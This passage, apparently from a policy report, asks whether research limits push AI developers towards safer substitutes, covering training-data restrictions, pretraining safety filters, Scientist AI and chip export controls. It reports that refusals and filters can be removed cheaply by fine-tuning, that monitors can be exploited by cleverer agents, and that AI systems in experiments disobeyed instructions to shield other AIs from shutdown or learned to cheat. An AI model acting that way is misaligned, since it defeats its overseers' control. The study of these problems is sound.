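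Because the EU restricted sales of cosmetics tested on animals, companies gained little by moving the tests abroad. But other laws worked against the ban. Until 2021 China required animal tests for most imported cosmetics, so a company that sold in both markets could still pay for them. Within Europe, chemical safety law can require animal tests to protect workers who handle an ingredient, and in 2023 an EU court upheld such a requirement for two sunscreen ingredients. A legal limit on a research method may have less effect than expected if another law requires evidence that only that method can provide.

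#### NIH's investment in alternatives

NIH has relied more on money. In September 2026 it announced five initiatives to move research towards methods based on human cells. It awarded $88 million to ten construction projects through a programme that had traditionally paid for many animal research facilities. It also offered more than $7 million in prizes for better sensors, and plans an automated laboratory for experiments on organoids, small clumps of human tissue that mimic an organ. NIH is recruiting grant reviewers who know these methods, which could weaken path dependence if reviewers trained on animal research tend to prefer animal studies.

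The construction money is less than 0.2% of NIH's annual budget of about $48 billion, and NIH still describes animals as an important tool. It has only begun asking institutions whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use. Without such a count, it will be hard to tell whether the new methods replace animal experiments or add to them, as research on iPS cells added to research on embryonic cells.

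In January 2026, NIH banned its funding for research with fetal tissue from elective abortions, effective immediately. Mind Matters' *NIH Bans Funding of Fetal Tissue Research*, an opinion article that supports the ban, quotes NIH's announcement that the policy covers its own laboratories as well as outside grants. NIH's director said that use of the tissue had already fallen greatly in recent years, so a further fall would not prove that the ban had led scientists to alternatives. Researchers with private money may also continue as before.

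### How the cases differ

| Case | Was a substitute in sight? | Could people measure the harm? | Was there one dominant funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, gene synthesis | No, it was hypothetical | Yes for American universities, but not for companies |
| Gene therapy | Yes, self-inactivating vectors | Yes, but only years later | No, but regulators had to approve every trial |
| Gain-of-function research | For some questions | No, because a pandemic is rare and its cause hard to prove | The US government, for American research |
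| Cosmetics tests on animals | For skin and eyes, but not for whole-body effects | Yes, by counting animals | No, but sellers needed access to the EU market |

Whether a limit redirects research seems to depend most on whether people already knew of a substitute. Gene synthesis, self-inactivating vectors and laboratory-grown skin all existed in some form before the limits that made them attractive, as did most of the candidate replacements for CFCs. Nobody had a promising idea for replacing animal tests for harm to fertility, and two decades of legal pressure have not produced a full replacement. For AI, this suggests asking which safer designs already work on a small scale before expecting a limit to produce one.

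Gene therapists could see that a vector caused leukaemia, find the reason and redesign it. Biologists working under the 1976 guidelines had no accidents to learn from, so they could not tell whether following the rules made them any safer. The risk that people might lose control of a powerful AI system is more like the biologists' case, though some everyday AI harms, such as bad medical advice, are more like the gene therapists'.

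A dominant funder can impose a limit quickly, without a new law. NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into interim rules the day after the conference ended. But NIH could bind only the research it funded, and Genentech won the race to produce insulin partly because it worked outside the rules. A rule on sales, like the EU's on cosmetics, or a requirement for approval, like that for gene therapy trials, would reach privately funded AI developers more easily than a condition on grants.

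### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are a biased sample because, like the discovery of iPS cells, they are famous. People remember Asilomar because scientists acted early, the feared disaster never came, and a huge industry followed. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in risk mitigation, examines the meeting as a success with possible lessons for AI.

A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose governments have imposed 100 limits on research and 20 of them led to a safer substitute. If historians write about 80% of those successes but only 10% of the other cases, readers will read about 16 successes and 8 other cases. They will conclude that limits produce safer substitutes two thirds of the time, when the true figure is one fifth.

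From 1975 the US required an ethics board to approve any federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation. The government let the board lapse in 1980 without repealing the requirement, so no such research could get federal money until Congress changed the law in 1993. The treatment had no substitute, and research moved to private clinics, which developed it with little federal oversight.

The bias can also make limits look less effective than they were, because dramatic failures become famous and prevented accidents leave nothing to write about. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every research restriction one agency imposed over several decades, and define success before anyone looked at the results. Even then, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened without each limit, and the records of many forgotten projects are probably too poor for that.

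## Experiments that train AI models on restricted data

AI researchers can sometimes test the effect of a restriction, where historians have to guess, by training two models in the same way, one on restricted data and one on unrestricted data. The comparison measures how much performance a developer loses by obeying a limit on training data. Some researchers have restricted data out of respect for the people who wrote it, and others to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

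The size of such an experiment depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trains on. Parameters are the adjustable strengths of the connections inside the model, and tokens are words and parts of words.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or that its owners allow anyone to use, change and share. The text comes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and Wikipedia. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma and compared them with models of about the same size trained on unlicensed text.

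| Model | Openly licensed text only? | Training tokens | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| MPT | No | 1 trillion | 54.3 |
| Comma | Yes | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 | No | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Comma | Yes | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | No | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Scores varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. The first Comma model scored higher than LLaMA on one programming test (36.5 to 19.9) but lower on a test of how everyday situations are likely to continue (62.6 to 76.2). Openly licensed text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports, from which models seem to learn this kind of common sense.

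These models also differ in how they were trained, so the table is a poor measure of how much the restriction reduces performance. For a cleaner comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on openly licensed text scored 40.8 on average, and the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7. Guessing would score about 29, so the first model's improvement over guessing was about 80% of the second's. This comparison may overstate the restriction's effect, because the openly licensed collection contained a lot of code and none of the tests involved programming. A model trained on the Pile, an older unlicensed collection, scored 39.6, slightly below the model trained on openly licensed text.

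Quantity is a bigger problem than quality. After filtering, the collection has about 460 billion tokens, so Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources six times to reach one trillion tokens and up to 16 times to reach two trillion. Qwen3's developers used nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered collection contains. The supply is growing, since about half of the original collection dates from 2020 or later. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled another collection, Common Corpus, with about two trillion tokens in many languages. *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data* (Willison, 2024) describes the first models from the team behind Common Corpus, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters.

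An open licence is also imperfect evidence of consent. People sometimes republish other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant, and Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources for this reason. Authors who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought about AI training.

### Models that honour publishers' opt-outs

A milder limit lets developers use any public web page unless its owner objects. Owners can object in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated programs may collect. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one model without data from any site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected before the site refused. This removed 8% of the tokens in the collection.

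Across ten general tests, the model trained without the refused data averaged 42.8, and the model trained without restrictions averaged 42.5. When the researchers also removed data from 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

These results do not rule out that opt-outs harm performance. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, both models scored 32%, while guessing would score 25%. Neither had learned enough for missing data to make much difference. On another test the restricted model scored five points higher, probably by chance, which suggests that the tests are too noisy to detect a small loss.

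Fan and colleagues found a drawback to honouring refusals when they looked at subjects separately. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens with the refusals honoured and trained it on 100 billion more, either still honouring the refusals or restoring the main refused sites in one subject.

| Test | Refusals honoured | Refused sites in that subject put back |
|---|---|---|
| Questions based on news reports | 65.1 | 64.6 (news sites) |
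| Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 (news sites) |
| Biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 (medical sites) |
| Claims about health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 (medical sites) |
| School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 (maths and science sites) |

Only medicine showed a consistent gap. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, even the medical sites made little difference, so honouring opt-outs may reduce performance more as models train on more data. Fan and colleagues did not test larger models.

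Removing news may have had so little effect because the restricted model was still trained on much of it. The share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared in The New York Times fell by only a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished its articles. Refusing therefore kept less of a publisher's text out of the training data than the publisher might expect.

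A Swiss team based at two universities and the national supercomputing centre applied the same kind of limit on a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Honouring site owners' refusals removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. If a site had no robots.txt file, the team treated its text as available. They also changed the training method to keep the models from reproducing their training text verbatim, and this worked even for passages repeated 128 times during training.

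| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | Coding and maths, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.1, then 3.3) | 67.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 74.6 |

Apertus is well behind in knowledge, coding and maths, but the opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of this. About 40% of its pretraining text was not in English, and its developers had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves other models' maths and coding. The smaller Apertus model scored 56.9 on factual knowledge, against 53.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The team did not train a matching model on unrestricted data, so the effect of the opt-outs on performance at this scale is unknown.

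The team did run a controlled test on post-training data. They trained an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model on a standard dataset, with and without the examples that had restrictive or unclear licences. Removing those examples lowered the average score on 13 tests from 44.3 to 41.7. Much of the loss came from one version of the MMLU exam, where the score fell from 51% to 25%, while several other scores rose slightly.

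### Whether synthetic text respects the limit

Developers who run out of permitted human writing can use synthetic text, written by another model. Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining* traces the idea to models such as Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. Microsoft reported that the model matched others ten times its size on tests of common sense.

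The company Pleias says it expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into about 75 billion tokens of synthetic text. Pleias' *SYNTH* reports that the company trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens from this collection. The larger, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters and took only 16 chips to train. Pleias says Baguettotron leads models of its size in general knowledge, school maths and questions that require combining several facts, and that similar models needed 10 to 50 times as much data. The smaller, Monad, has 56 million parameters and does better than guessing on the same tests. These results are impressive for such small models, but Baguettotron is about a two-hundredth of the size of the larger Apertus model, and it is unclear how far the method would scale.

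It is also unclear whether training on synthetic text respects authors' rights. If the model that generated the text was trained on unlicensed books, the new model benefits from those books even though its developer never used them directly. Whether this matters depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. Synthetic text mostly avoids copying authors' sentences, although a model can repeat passages it has memorised, but it still lets another developer profit from authors' work without their consent.

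Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text because it isn't settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were less strict when they trained Apertus. They report filtering its post-training data by licence but using answers written by Llama and Qwen models to teach it which responses to prefer. The companies behind those models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whose rights they respected.

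A regulator could require every model in the chain to comply with the limit. A developer might then use Comma to generate the synthetic text, but Comma would be a weaker teacher than the best unrestricted models. Alternatively, the regulator could allow text from any model that existed before a cut-off date, as President Bush did with stem cell lines. This would avoid rewarding new violations, but it would favor companies that had already trained on unlicensed work.

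### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers often let a model learn dangerous information and then train it to refuse dangerous requests, but the information stays in the model. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a user can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning).

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether it is safer to remove information about dangerous biology before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small model to recheck the flagged documents and kept about half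 of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The standard question set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

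The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The tested safeguards that developers add after pretraining resisted less than a tenth as much. Also training the filtered models on false biology did not help, and often improved their scores on the test questions.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on questions about these topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model appeared to know. Scores for prose, code, maths and ordinary science did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew so little about weapons that the experiment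 is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in testing but fail in use. One of their methods was the best at recognising harmful documents in an artificial test set. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than an unfiltered one. A regulator who certified filters only by their accuracy on sample documents could therefore approve one that fails in use.

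### Larger and later tests of safety filtering

Later experiments suggest that filtering affects larger models more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Removing tokens suppressed medical knowledge as well as removing documents did, and it damaged other abilities less. For their largest models, the filter was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the computing power available for learning medicine.

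In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations change a protein, but someone might misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, most of the protection applied to one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others.

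The filtering was also cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities of their largest model with less than $80 of computing time, and they estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the filter was durable. It withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, much better than earlier safeguards did, but that is only about 0.05% of what the model originally trained on. An attacker would still need suitable data and some skill.

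The computing needed to restore a protein model's ability to predict viral sequences rose faster than the model's size. The largest model needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much as a model a twentieth of its size. If the cost rose only in proportion to size from there on, restoring a model a thousand times as large as the largest one would cost about $50,000 to $80,000. If it kept rising faster than size, it would cost more. Even the lower figure might deter a lone amateur, but it would not deter a government or a well-funded group.

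Developers may be able to raise the cost of this fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) again used medical knowledge as a stand-in, alternating ordinary pretraining steps with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Twenty times $80 is only $1,600, so the method would have to become much stronger, or work better in larger models, to stop a determined attacker.

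Filtering also does nothing about information that a model receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous material when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard made this harder, but no combination they tried held up when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could make use of this weakness by giving sensitive reference material only to researchers it trusts.

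All of these studies concern knowledge that people might misuse. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also remove writing about how AI systems might deceive or sabotage the people who run them, but they have not tested this.

### Rights and safety can pull apart

A rule that required AI models to be trained only on openly licensed text could make them more dangerous by increasing the share of technical biology in their training data. About a third of the tokens in the main training mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used came from scientific papers, many of them on medicine and biology, because scientists often publish under open licences. These papers may explain Comma's relative strength in academic subjects.

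The safety experiments did little for authors. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from a collection that came mostly from ordinary web pages, whose writers had not agreed to the use of their work. A developer can respect authors' wishes and remove harmful material at the same time, but a regulator who wants both has to require both. The Apertus team, for example, honoured opt-outs and also removed the most abusive 5% of documents in several languages.

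### Whether leading developers would adopt the substitutes

Safety filtering has spread without a law requiring it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that leading companies could easily afford filtering but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did it. In 2025, O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he had seen little about filtering from developers of open models. Maiwald and colleagues now describe filtering as widely used, including for biological models.

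Developers have less reason to restrict themselves to openly licensed text than to adopt safety filters. A safety filter uses little computing power and removes knowledge that few customers need, but training only on openly licensed text would exclude most of their data. The Comma models match systems from 2023 and early 2024, and a company that sold one today would lose its customers to unrestricted rivals. According to the theory of directed technical change, a binding limit matters most in this situation.

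But the experiments cannot show that a legal limit would lead frontier developers to use the Common Pile or anything like it. The people who built Comma and Apertus wanted the restriction to work, while a company that resented it would look for the cheapest way to comply. Frontier developers might instead buy licences from large publishers, use synthetic text from a model the law doesn't cover, or train abroad.

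How much ability frontier models would lose is also uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments is small by current standards. The Apertus team used up to 4,096 chips, while leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. The experiments also mostly restricted pretraining data. A company that lost some of that data might recover much of the lost ability through reinforcement learning, in which case a limit on data would weaken its models and slow its progress less than these experiments suggest.

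## Safer AI designs offered as substitutes, and how ready they are

Filtering the training data changes what a model knows, but developers still train it to imitate people and then reward it for getting results. Some researchers regard this training method as the main danger and want developers to build a different kind of system. If such a system worked nearly as well, a limit on today's methods could push developers towards it. Otherwise, developers would mostly respond to a limit by delaying their work, relocating or using a worse substitute.

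### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, which would predict and explain without having goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors introduced it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They offered it as an alternative to the general agents that leading companies were building, systems that plan and act by themselves on almost any task. They warned that such agents might deceive people or protect themselves against their operators' wishes. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal that June.

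Bengio blames both main stages of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning, for dangerous behavior in AI models. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that pretraining gives models human drives such as self-preservation. He cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. People might do this for each other, but it is hard to see how it would help a model with its task. Reinforcement learning adds to the danger because a system that learns to achieve results may also learn to cheat or to pursue aims nobody gave it.

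*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to train an AI system. A program first relabels the training text, so that from an article saying the Earth is flat, the system learns only that a certain author made this claim. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that any statement in ordinary language is true. To explain why someone wrote that the Earth is flat, it has to evaluate whether the Earth is flat, along with other explanations, such as the beliefs of the author's friends. A user can later ask it what is true instead of what people would say.

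Training rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of past data. Developers are not allowed to choose between versions of it based on what happened after people acted on its predictions. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which has no goal that depends on whether its forecasts lead people to act foolishly. Finally, ordinary code outside the network acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

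### How far the safety proof goes

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort randomly initialised networks into groups that fit the data about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the chance of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R really are small.

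They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many errors that all favour the same plan. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users requires it to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If 1% of networks would make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure changes enormously if one mistaken belief can cause many errors:

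| How the 10,000 errors arise | Share of networks that make them all |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10^−20,000 |
| From one mistaken belief about each user | 10^−200 |
| From one mistaken belief about all users | 1 in 100 |

C should be small because training doesn't reward a network for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. This is plausible but hard to check, because training doesn't pick at random among networks that fit the data equally well, and nobody knows exactly which kinds it favours. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither number can be calculated in practice. Testers could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors, but they couldn't prove it by finding none.

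The guardrail also checks one answer at a time. If each answer raised the odds of harm by 7% and the effects compounded, 100 answers would multiply the odds by about 870. The theorem therefore also assumes that even a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within the agreed risk over the whole period of use. Developers would have to check this assumption for each use.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, although it describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions. The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds with it.

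### What LawZero has built

In November 2026 LawZero's research page listed theory and experiments on existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The July paper specifies what the relabelling program must do but doesn't provide a finished one. So nobody can yet compare Scientist AI with a general agent on any task. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

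Funding for these designs has grown faster than the evidence for them. LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors, as The Logic reported, and had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy by April 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

Bengio plans two kinds of test. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would continue training larger existing models by the new method, to see whether they became more honest without losing ability. The second test is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. Loss of ability is also hard to measure. Most of the open-weight models LawZero tried lost points on standard tests after a little further training on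 any data, probably because their developers had prepared them for those tests.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent with little more than a loop of ordinary code that asks how likely each of a thousand actions is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one, and repeats. Bengio agrees, and intends to build an agent himself because customers want them. He would train the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm as a single network, so that the first doesn't learn to exploit the second's errors. He believes similar mathematics will guarantee this agent's safety, but the 2026 proof doesn't extend to it.

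Someone else could still build an agent without the guardrail, or tell it to preserve itself. Bengio thinks people using AI to seize power are now probably a greater danger than unintended loss of control, and he wants international agreements to address that danger. Scientist AI would therefore be a safer substitute with respect to unintended loss of control, but it could be as useful to a would-be dictator as any other capable system.

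Another doubt is whether a system that only predicts would be useful in practice. Agents can learn by trial and error, and earlier language models encoded a great deal of knowledge but struggled to use a web page. Bengio replies that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which experiments would be most informative, and the guardrail could veto harmful ones. He expects it to become more capable than today's models because it would learn causes instead of repeating what people say, but no one has yet trained one to test this.

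LawZero's first product is meant to be less ambitious, a guardrail that companies would add to their existing agents. Bengio says it could use less computing power than the agent because it only has to predict harm. But he also criticises the small monitors companies use now because a cleverer agent could find loopholes in them. A small Scientist AI might have the same weakness, even if it were perfectly honest. A guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed.

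*AI Safety* (2026) also treats Scientist AI as only one part of a safe system, which would need independent checks and operational controls.

### Narrow tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a simpler alternative in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but can do only one job. A program that predicts protein shapes may outperform any human at that task, but it can't make plans and has no information about people. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties tool AI. He would use law and limits on computing power to keep developers from combining all three.

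Unlike Scientist AI, many narrow tools already exist and work well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures so accurately that a general agent asked to predict one would do best to run AlphaFold. In 2023 the company's GraphCast beat the leading European weather model on about 90% of measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Both tasks have plentiful data in a specialized format, and general knowledge helps little with them.

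Narrow systems do worse when a task requires broad reasoning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, working from the problems in English and within the contestants' time limit. A developer restricted to narrow tools would probably have scored lower.

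Narrow tools also earn less from customers who want to automate whole jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as saying of agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck." Narrow systems are cheap to run and may sell well in medicine or engineering, where buyers want one job done reliably, but that doesn't show they would replace agents rather than exist alongside them. Since researchers follow the larger market, a law would probably have to keep general agents out of that market.

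Narrow systems are not necessarily safe either. Some protein models could help someone design a virus, and they are among the narrowest AI systems. Users can also connect many narrow tools to a general model that decides which ones to use, and so rebuild much of what Aguirre wants to prevent.

### Formal guarantees

Engineers can sometimes prove that software will behave as intended. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, described how to do something similar for AI. The developer would need a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system's actions will meet that definition, or puts an upper limit on the chance that they won't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme on this approach. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee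 for a general-purpose model.

The labour of writing proofs used to be the obvious obstacle. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system. The work took around 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, which removes much of this labour. Such proofs also let people get useful work from an AI they don't trust, because a small, well-tested program can check the proof whether or not the AI was honest.

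Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the harder problem of deciding what to prove. A programmer can define exactly what it means to sort a list, but Bengio now considers it essentially impossible to write a formula for whether someone suffers harm, at least where people and society are involved. The Scientist AI design uses descriptions of harm in ordinary language instead. If a description has several possible meanings, the Predictor should become less certain, and the guardrail will then tend to withhold the answer. This approach gives a weaker guarantee, and people still have to name the right harms.

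A proof also holds only as far as its model of the world is correct. The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed that attackers could steal secrets from most modern processors by measuring small timing differences, which a proof of that kind does not cover. A laboratory robot or a power grid is easier to model than a conversation, so guarantees will probably come first for systems with a limited job. For general agents, the nearer-term use of AI-written proofs is to secure the software that confines those agents.

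### Models that people can read

Developers could also build models whose workings people can follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that courts and banks should stop using opaque models for important decisions, because simple ones often do as well. Her group used a few rules based on age and past offences to predict reoffending about as accurately as a commercial system that some American courts used.

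No such rules can write a computer program or hold a conversation. In November 2025 OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand by forcing almost all of their internal connections to zero. Researchers could then trace how a model did simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, through circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the models were very small and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. At the lower figure, a model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion. Better methods and chips might reduce this expense, but at present few developers would accept it unless the law required it.

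Scientist AI would be readable in a different way, because a person could inspect the whole argument behind an answer. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that bear on a question, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and these feed into the answer. This is better than the written reasoning of today's models, which may not be the real basis for their answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument might still leave out beliefs encoded in the network that it cannot express in words.

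### When a limit also restricts the substitute

Scientist AI would use the same raw data, chips and kinds of neural network as today's models. This makes switching easier, because developers could keep most of their skills and equipment. But because of this overlap, a carelessly written limit could also block the substitute. Bengio says the agent version would probably need about as much computing power as the best existing systems, so a cap on computing power would stop it too. A ban on unlicensed training data would remove much of what the Predictor learns from.

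A cap on pretraining loss might even steer developers away from safer designs. Bengio describes his method, Scientist AI, as much closer to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Depending on how regulators measured loss, a cap could restrict his design and leave developers free to expand reinforcement learning. A rule against rewarding models for their effects on the world would favour Scientist AI, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power because inspectors would have to examine how a company trains its models.

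The substitutes also depend on existing AI models. LawZero wants to adapt them, and researchers who use AI to write safety proofs need models that are good at mathematics, so a limit would have to leave current models available to both.

### Whether subsidy could do the job alone

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) suggests that governments and funders change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and, where necessary, delaying those that increase it. Protective technologies can make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against its effects, or replace it. For AI, examples would be better monitoring of agents, software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them, and Scientist AI.

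Subsidies alone work best for defences such as secure software, which makes a hospital harder to attack whether or not AI developers care about safety. Monitoring helps only if developers adopt it. A replacement for current AI designs must also win over the developers' customers, which takes more than a modest subsidy.

The grant is also far smaller than what the leading companies spend. It is worth C$300 million, or roughly US$200 million, while Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, put the companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. By that estimate, the grant is at most about a thousandth of their spending. Bengio calls such amounts "peanuts" but thinks they can pay for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, which governments could afford if they wanted to.

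Bengio argues that companies take risks because they know of no design that is both competitive and safe, and that most would adopt one if it existed. He hopes a successful demonstration would persuade them to switch and make it easier for governments to regulate. But companies may not pay for most of the engineering until a limit binds them, as happened with the replacements for CFCs.

Much therefore depends on how much ability a safer design gives up, which LawZero's tests are meant to measure. If the loss is negligible, subsidies could persuade most developers to switch, and Bengio would still want a law for the few who refused. If the loss is large, public funding could get the safer system built but could not make companies choose it while a more capable agent remained legal.

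## Observed effects of existing limits on AI

Governments already restrict some inputs and uses of AI, although nobody designed these limits to move developers towards a safer system such as Scientist AI. The largest are the US export controls that have kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies since October 2022. The US imposed them for national security, and a Chinese company cannot regain access by making its models safer. The controls therefore show how developers respond when a key input becomes scarce and they get no benefit from improving safety.

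### What the chip controls restrict

The 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then sold China weaker versions that stayed within the rules, such as the H800. The US tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, partly to close such gaps.

Chinese companies could still rent the forbidden chips in other countries until November 2026, when BIS (2026), the US export control agency, issued a rule restricting this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and far fewer than leading developers use for training. Data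 centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

### How Chinese developers responded

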